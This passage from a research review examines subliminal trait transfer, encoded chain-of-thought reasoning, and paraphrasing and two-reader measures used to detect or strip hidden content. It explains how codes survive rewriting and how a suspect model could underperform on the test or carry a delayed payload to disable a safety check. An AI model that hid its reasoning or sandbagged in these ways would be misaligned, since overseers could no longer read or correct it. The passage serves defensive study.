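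The two kinds of data probably also carry traits in different ways. In the number experiments, the signal is an arbitrary quirk of one model, so it seldom transfers to a student built from a different model. *Phantom Transfer* worked on students from several developers, so its data must contain something that different models respond to in similar ways. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn shared associations between a subject and particular wording or framing. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a trait can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of meanings.

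Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, found traces of such associations. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the representation of a clean model's answer to the same prompt, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then found the words with representations closest to this average. For the pro-Catholic data from GPT-4.1, these included "compassion", "dignity" and "spirituality".

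When Jürß and Liò could compare the data with a clean version of the same teacher, this method scored 0.83 at identifying the general subject of the bias, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they had to use other models, it scored 0.46. The trace is spread across the whole dataset and is too faint to show that any single answer is biased. A paraphraser that preserves the meaning of each answer could therefore preserve the trace too.

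The prompts matter for the same reason. As with deliberate codes, a story leaves the teacher many more choices that a faithful rewriter must keep than the answer to an equation does. When Draganov and colleagues trained students on 5,000 answers to the most open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, the students named the target more than half the time. With 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended prompts, they named it less than 20 percent of the time. Prasanna and colleagues found that mathematics solutions alone passed on little of the animal preference.

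Answer length may explain why paraphrasing whole answers removed much more of the trait in one study than in the other. The answers in *Phantom Transfer* were very short, so the paraphraser had little to change. It turned "Charlotte Bronte." into "By Charlotte Bronte." In a list of things people forget for a party, it replaced the British "bin liners" with "trash bags" but kept the same three items. In the other study, Llama paraphrased long answers and shortened many of them, which would have removed more of the teacher's choices along with more of its mathematics.

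These explanations are plausible but unproven, because the studies also used different traits, teachers, students and rewriters. An experiment that varied only the length of the answers would help test them.

### A rewriter can add its own traits

Gisler, He and Qiu studied what happens when the paraphrasing model has the trait. They wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, and had it paraphrase the sentences. A second model discarded any paraphrase that did not closely preserve the meaning. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

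The student's preference for dolphins was 19 percentage points higher than that of a student trained on paraphrases from a copy without the instruction. The difference was 11 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. The results hardly changed when the original sentences insulted the animal. Training on faithful paraphrases of insults to dolphins, written by the model instructed to love dolphins, still produced an 18-point difference. Another judge found softened or reversed criticism in fewer than 0.5 percent of the paraphrases, too few to explain the effect.

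A model that rewrites training data therefore acts as a second teacher. If it shares a base model with the student, the student may acquire its hidden traits even when every paraphrase is accurate. Prasanna and colleagues avoid most of this risk by using the untrained student as the rewriter, since it has no traits that the student lacks. A rewriter from a different base model should also be safer, although *Phantom Transfer* shows that some traits transfer between model families.

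### Alternatives to rewriting

An overseer could discard the teacher's answers and have a trusted model answer the same prompts from scratch. This would remove everything the teacher contributed, including its skill. Prasanna and colleagues tested a partial version, replacing 5, 10 or 20 percent of the teacher's data with answers from the untrained student. Both the animal preference and the improvement in mathematics shrank as more of the data was replaced.

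Using fewer examples and leaving their text unchanged worked better than any of the researchers' rewrites. Training on 1,000 examples sixteen times, instead of on 16,000 examples once, reduced the animal preference from 34 to 2 percent and kept the improvement in mathematics. The researchers suspect that a student model that sees the same examples repeatedly memorises particular wordings and picks up less of the faint tendency behind them. Nobody has shown that this works for more complex traits, such as a disposition to deceive.

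Egan and colleagues correct the student after training. They have one teacher write datasets for several different tasks and train a separate copy of the student on each. A hidden trait should change all the copies in much the same way, while the skills they learn vary by task. The researchers therefore identify the most consistent change across the copies and remove it from the student's parameters. In tests with animal preferences, this suppressed the trait with almost no loss of performance, and they did not have to specify the animal. The method could miss a trait that some datasets pass on much more strongly than others.

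In some training, there is no teacher's text to rewrite. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper subtitled *traits travel through a judge's scores*, describes a student that learned only from its own answers and the scores another model gave them. The student still picked up the judge's hidden preference. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the same preference into a judge based on a different model. An overseer could round the scores, but transfer depends on how the judge ranks the student's answers against one another, so rounding would help only where it gave the same score to answers that had scored differently.

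## What does rewriting cost in capability, and how can the cost be measured?

When Prasanna and colleagues paraphrased a teacher's answers in full, the student lost much of its improvement in mathematics. The score alone doesn't show how much of the drop came from missing solution steps and how much from the loss of some other signal in the teacher's wording. The same question arises whenever a reader does worse with rewritten text, because the rewriter may have removed a payload, as intended, or legitimate content, in which case the overseer needs a better rewriter. The studies of selective rewriting and prompt-injection filters counted altered messages or failed tasks, which doesn't separate the two kinds of loss.

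### What a rewrite can cost

In their loan experiment, Anwar and colleagues had a model paraphrase summaries of loan applications under either a light or an aggressive instruction. To check whether the paraphrases preserved the content, they had the same model compare 600 originals with each kind of paraphrase. It judged that the light paraphrases did so in 97 percent of cases and the aggressive ones in 84 percent.

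Some of the aggressive paraphrases lost detail, replacing an exact figure such as $11,457 with "more than $11,000" or omitting it. Others introduced errors. One changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount, making them twelve times as high. "12 years" became "a decade and a half", "full-time" became "permanent", and some paraphrases added claims that weren't in the original. A weaker paraphraser would probably add more errors, because it would also misunderstand some of what it read.

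Some content can't be acceptably paraphrased. Rewording a quotation makes it inaccurate, and changing one character of a program may break it. An overseer can protect such passages by having ordinary software replace each one with a placeholder before the rewrite and restore it afterwards. This also preserves any hidden payload in them, so the overseer still has to consider whether the sender could have chosen a different number or variable name.

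Rewriting also takes time and computation. The aggressive paraphrases ranged from 10 percent shorter than the originals to 32 percent longer, depending on the signal, so the rewriter wrote about as much text as the sender. A rewriter with a tenth as many parameters as the sender needs roughly a tenth as much computation per token. The delay can be more serious, especially when the rewriter works on a chain of thought piece by piece, because the model has to wait for each rewrite and process the new wording before it continues. If both models write 100 tokens a second, a chain of 10,000 tokens takes at least 200 seconds instead of 100.

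| Cost | Example | How an overseer can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost detail | An exact expense becomes "more than $11,000" | Ask questions that only the missing detail can answer |
| Added errors | Annual expenses become monthly ones | Check each claim in the rewrite against the original |
| Broken exact content | A program no longer runs | Run its tests, and compare numbers and quotations automatically |
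| Time and tokens | The model waits for each rewritten piece | Time the whole task and count the tokens of both models |

To find out whether the damage affected decisions, Anwar and colleagues paraphrased 2,000 summaries that carried no hidden signal. A model that had learned to predict loan decisions from ordinary summaries was right 69 percent of the time on the originals, 67 percent on the light paraphrases and 66 percent on the aggressive ones. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and the financial details allow at most about 70 percent accuracy. The aggressive paraphrases therefore lost about a sixth of the summaries' improvement over guessing, although the margin of error is almost as large as that loss.

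Aggressive paraphrasing also made the model's decisions more lenient, which average accuracy doesn't show. The model accepted 74 percent of the loan applications it should have accepted, up from 71, but rejected only 59 percent of those it should have rejected, down from 67. The paraphrases used vague wording that left out the high expenses and negative cash flow that justified a rejection.

### Rewriting a chain of thought in progress

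A model that writes out its reasoning depends on its own earlier text, so damage to that text can ruin the answer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) measures this dependence with the load-bearing gap,

Δ = succ(π) − succ(π^Φ).

Here succ(π) is the accuracy of a model π with its own chain of thought, and succ(π^Φ) is its accuracy after an intervention Φ has replaced the chain. The paper considers replacements that don't depend on what the model wrote, such as a standard filler text. It proves that on maximally serial tasks, roughly those in which each step needs the result of the one before, any such replacement reduces accuracy to what the model could achieve without reasoning, however the model is trained. A large drop after deleting the chain therefore shows only that the model needed its reasoning, whether that reasoning was honest or in code.

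Paraphrasing a chain of thought can lower accuracy, though the drop should be smaller if the paraphraser, which reads the chain, preserves its meaning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered chains of thought in several ways and let the models continue from the altered text. Paraphrasing reduced the share of correct final answers more consistently than any other intervention, even though a separate check showed that the paraphrases preserved the meaning.

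The likely reason is a change in tone. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15 percent of sampled sentences expressed doubt about the preceding steps. Most interventions made the models express more doubt for about five sentences, and doubt was slightly more common in the chains that eventually reached the right answer. Paraphrasing made the models express less doubt. A paraphraser may treat a phrase such as "wait, let me check that" as padding because it contains no mathematics, but the phrase can prompt the model to find its own mistake. The phrase hides nothing, so any accuracy lost by removing it is a loss of ordinary capability.

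Paraphrasing can also turn a routine check into a claim that the reasoning is wrong. Fabien Roger's *Do Reasoning Models Use Their Scratchpad Like We Do?* (2025) includes samples of paraphrased reasoning. In one, Claude correctly works out that the cosecant of 330 degrees is −2, then decides to double-check the result. The paraphrase reads, "This is wrong. Let's double-check this computation." A model that continued from there would start by looking for an error that didn't exist.

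Interrupting a model's reasoning can also reduce its accuracy. When Roger asked a model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without paraphrasing any of them, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 7 percent. Comparing paraphrased blocks with uninterrupted reasoning would have wrongly attributed this loss to paraphrasing. A fairer comparison would use the same blocks with and without paraphrasing. Roger also suggested first training the model on its own unparaphrased reasoning in blocks, so that it was familiar with the format before paraphrasing began.

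### Anthropic's test

Roger avoided the problem of interruption by paraphrasing finished chains of thought and training a new model on them. The test asks whether a model can reason as well in paraphrased language as in the original language:

1. Roger collected 10,000 chains of thought that had led an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to correct answers on mathematics problems.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased them under instructions to use a standard style. It chose its words partly at random, to break any regular link between the old wording and the new.
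3. Roger trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model (the model before its training in reasoning) on the originals and another copy on the paraphrases.
4. Both copies then solved problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, each writing its own chain of thought from start to finish.

The two copies scored almost the same. A copy trained to answer without reasoning did much worse, and so did one trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. The extra computation from writing more tokens therefore could not explain the benefit of reasoning. The content of the text had to matter, and most of it evidently survived paraphrasing.

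In the comments on the post, Roger estimated how much encoded reasoning could have gone unnoticed. He assumed that paraphrasing had broken at least a fifth of any links between wording and later reasoning. Breaking all of them would then cause a loss of at most about five times the observed difference, or about 7 percentage points. Reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points. A difference of 5 points would have made him very concerned, because five times that is 25 points, about half the benefit of reasoning.

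Roger acknowledged that this bound is rough. The assumed fifth comes from his impression of the paraphrases. With 1,500 answers per model and accuracy between 80 and 90 percent, chance alone could produce a difference of two or three points, which is more than the observed difference of about 1.4. Allowing for that would raise the bound to as much as 20 points, which is still well below 50.

Anthropic has since used the test on newer models and published the results in system cards, where it reports a model's safety tests. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 had a section on ruling out encoded content. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes a version of the test that used 11,000 mathematics transcripts and questions from AIME 2025, an American competition for strong high-school students. Claude Sonnet 4 did the paraphrasing, with a new prompt that made it copy fewer long passages.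 In April 2026 Anthropic repeated the test for Claude Mythos Preview with 9,000 transcripts and an internal mathematics benchmark.

In both cases, the copies trained on originals and on paraphrases performed very similarly. *Section 4b*, a set of online notes on the Mythos Preview card, gives the accuracy as about 86 percent for both. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information these models use when reasoning about mathematics tasks. It cautioned that a model without encoded reasoning may still leave relevant information out of its chain of thought.

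The test takes so much computation that Anthropic ran it on material from earlier versions of both models instead of the final ones. Anthropic expected any encoding to develop gradually, and those versions had already been through most of their reinforcement learning. The cards for Claude Mythos 5 in June and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September have no section on the test and instead report how well each model can control what it writes in its reasoning. The test would have been informative for Mythos 5, because Anthropic described its reasoning as denser and more full of jargon than that of earlier models. Dense reasoning is not necessarily encoded, but it's harder to judge by reading.

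### What the test can miss

If the two scores are equal, either the original reasoning contained no useful code, or the code survived paraphrasing and both copies learned it. The loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues showed that light paraphrasing under instructions like Roger's leaves most simple codes intact. They did not test the new prompt from the 2026 system cards, which may do better against codes carried by wording, though not against those carried by content.

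A paraphraser may also change how a hidden message is encoded without removing it. Suppose a model writes a numbered list when a hidden bit is 1 and a bulleted list when it is 0. If the paraphraser turns every numbered list into bullets and every bulleted list into plain sentences, the text still carries the bit, and a new model can learn to use it. To remove the bit, the paraphraser has to give both kinds of list the same format or choose the format at random. Roger saw a lot of this standardising in the samples but did not measure it.

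Equal scores could also mean that neither copy learned the code. The original model may have developed it over a long period of reinforcement learning, and about 10,000 examples may be too few to teach it to another model. Both copies would then reason in plain language while the original kept using its code. Comparing the copies with the original would help, because if the code was useful but didn't transfer, both copies should score lower than the original. Lower scores would not prove that there was a code, since a little training on examples rarely reproduces everything a model learned over a longer period.

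Unequal scores are ambiguous too, because the paraphraser may have dropped honest steps. Roger limited this by discarding the roughly one in ten chains whose length changed by more than 25 percent. Paraphrases may also be harder to learn from, because a base model has seen little text in that style. A similar problem appeared when Roger deleted words at random before training. The model did slightly worse with 5 percent of the words deleted and much worse with 20 percent. The effect was about the same for originals and paraphrases, so the extra loss probably came from the difficulty of learning from broken sentences and not from a code.

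Running this kind of test on a model with a known code shows whether the test can detect one. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) does this with a model trained to encode its reasoning. The paper's measure of paraphrasability was negative for that model under every paraphrasing setting tried. This is good evidence that paraphrasing can expose the kind of code that was planted, but a code that developed on its own during training might be more robust.

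The choice of task also limits the test, because mathematics scores reveal hidden content only if it helps with mathematics. If a model used a code in one problem out of a hundred, or used it only to plan how to get around a safety check, the average score would hardly change.

### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose to measure hidden content by giving the same text to two readers. The receiver knows the code. The other reader, which they call the Sentinel, is about equally capable but doesn't know it. Both attempt a task with known answers, first without the text and then with it. If *U* is the best average score a reader can achieve, the receiver's gain from the text is

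I_rec = U_rec(with the text) − U_rec(without it),

and the comparison reader's gain, I_sen, has the same form. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains:

Δ_steg = I_rec − I_sen.

When the score is accuracy, the gap is in percentage points. Dividing it by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap,

Δ_steg / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec.

When the gap and the receiver's gain are both positive, this is the share of the text's usefulness that only the receiver can access. It is 0 if the other reader benefits equally and 1 if the other reader doesn't benefit.

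A test of the measure on the coin-flip task compared the model that writes "Sun" and "Moon" with a second that could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails, and a third that used no code. The second model's reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. The first model gained 37 points from the same text, a normalised gap of 0.29. The third model's normalised gap was 0.92, which corresponds to a gain of about 4 points.

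A model with half of a code can apparently work out much of the rest, so counting unknown code words would not have predicted these results. The model with no code was also missing two words when it read the reasoning of the "Sun" and "Moon" model, but the normalised gap was 0.70 instead of 0.29.

The comparison reader's ability and effort also affect the gap. When Anwar and colleagues made a reader without the code spend more tokens on the text, it more often worked out what "Sun" and "Moon" meant, and the gap shrank. A reader that answers too quickly therefore makes a text seem to hide more than it does. In another experiment, with fully legible reasoning, a much smaller model gained more from the text than the receiver did, because it had done worse without it. This made the gap negative, an effect that would partly mask a real code.

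### Closing the gap by translating

A rewriter can close the gap by reducing the receiver's gain or by increasing the comparison reader's gain. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to shrink the gap in coin-flip reasoning. It left the receiver's gain about the same and raised the comparison reader's gain substantially, almost to the receiver's level.

The improvement in readability came from the reward for a smaller gap. When the researchers trained another paraphraser only to help with the task and preserve the receiver's answers, it did not make the code much more readable. A reward for preserving performance does not favor explaining a code over copying it, since copying the code words preserves performance just as well.

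Translating hidden content lets an overseer read it but, unlike deleting it, still passes it to the receiver. If the content were a plan to disable a safety check, the overseer would be safe only if somebody read the translation and acted on it. For an overseer that wants to block hidden content, a small gap after rewriting is therefore reassuring only if the receiver's gain has fallen too.

### Splitting the loss

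The two readers can also help separate the capability lost in a rewrite from the rewrite's benefit. In this invented example, both answer the same yes-or-no questions.

| | No text | Original text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 50% | 90% | 78% |
| Comparison reader | 50% | 80% | 77% |

Before the rewrite, the receiver gains 40 points from the text and the comparison reader gains 30, a gap of 10 points, or 0.25 when normalised. After the rewrite, they gain 28 and 27 points, a gap of 1 point, or 0.04 when normalised.

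The receiver has lost 12 points in all. The comparison reader never had access to the code, so its loss of 3 points must come from ordinary content. If the same damage cost the receiver 3 points, the other 9 came from hidden content:

12 points lost = 3 from ordinary content + 9 from hidden content.

The rewrite has removed nine tenths of the hidden advantage and one tenth of what the comparison reader gained from the text.

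This split assumes that damage to ordinary content hurts both readers equally. If the receiver relied more on a missing detail and lost 6 points because of it, only 6 points would be left for hidden content. The receiver may also be used to its own style of reasoning, so a change of style may hurt it more than it hurts the other reader. An overseer could test the assumption by giving both readers rewrites of texts known to contain no hidden content. If the receiver loses more points than the other reader on those, the overseer should subtract the difference from its estimate of hidden content.

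The split works only for a rewriter that deletes information. Suppose another rewriter translates the code, so the receiver still scores 90 percent and the comparison reader's score rises from 80 to 89. The gap again shrinks from 10 points to 1, but the receiver has lost nothing. The formula would give an ordinary loss of −9 points and a hidden loss of 9, because the translation turned hidden content into ordinary content. An overseer therefore needs to report both readers' scores as well as the gap.

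The estimate also needs a lot of data, because it combines the errors of four scores. With 1,000 questions per score, the 9-point estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points. With 100 questions per score, the margin is about 15 points, which would make the result almost uninformative.

### The split on real summaries

The loan experiment allows a similar calculation. In one version, the summaries used numbered lists for English applicants and dashes for Welsh ones. Aggressive paraphrasing reduced the receiver's accuracy by 26 points, from 100 to 74 percent. The comparison reader's accuracy hardly changed, so the gap between the two also fell by 26 points, from 34 to 8. By this method, the whole loss came from the hidden signal.

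Yet the judge had found damaged content in 12 percent of the paraphrases it checked for that signal. Both results can be true because a reader's score reflects only damage that affects the task. A wrong job title may not change a loan decision, but it could matter a great deal to someone checking the applicant's identity. An overseer should measure the drop in score on every task people will use the text for, or check the facts directly.

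Another result shows how a fixed receiver can make a rewriter look better than it is. When the signal was the choice between "employment" and "job", aggressive paraphrasing reduced the gap from 28 points to −32. A true gap between well-matched readers can't be negative, because a receiver could always ignore its code and read the text as the other reader does. This receiver kept applying its old code to the changed words, and its accuracy fell to 38 percent. An overseer should retrain the receiver on rewritten text before concluding that a signal is gone.

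An unprepared comparison reader can instead make the gap look too large. For a signal in the capitalisation of headings, the gap was 52 points before paraphrasing, partly because the comparison reader was right only 48 percent of the time. It had trained on short, bulleted summaries and accepted almost every applicant when given long, cautious ones. When the researchers let it restate each summary in its own style first, it was right 65 percent of the time, which reduces the gap to about 35 points.

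If the code is unknown, the suspect model itself has to act as the receiver, and it might deliberately underperform on the test to make the gap look small. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because ignoring the text would look suspicious. To avoid suspicion, the model would have to do about as well as the comparison reader, which it can't do reliably if the overseer keeps that reader's identity secret or uses several readers. The model could also pass without underperforming if the payload were an instruction to act weeks later, since the gap measures only effects that appear during the task.
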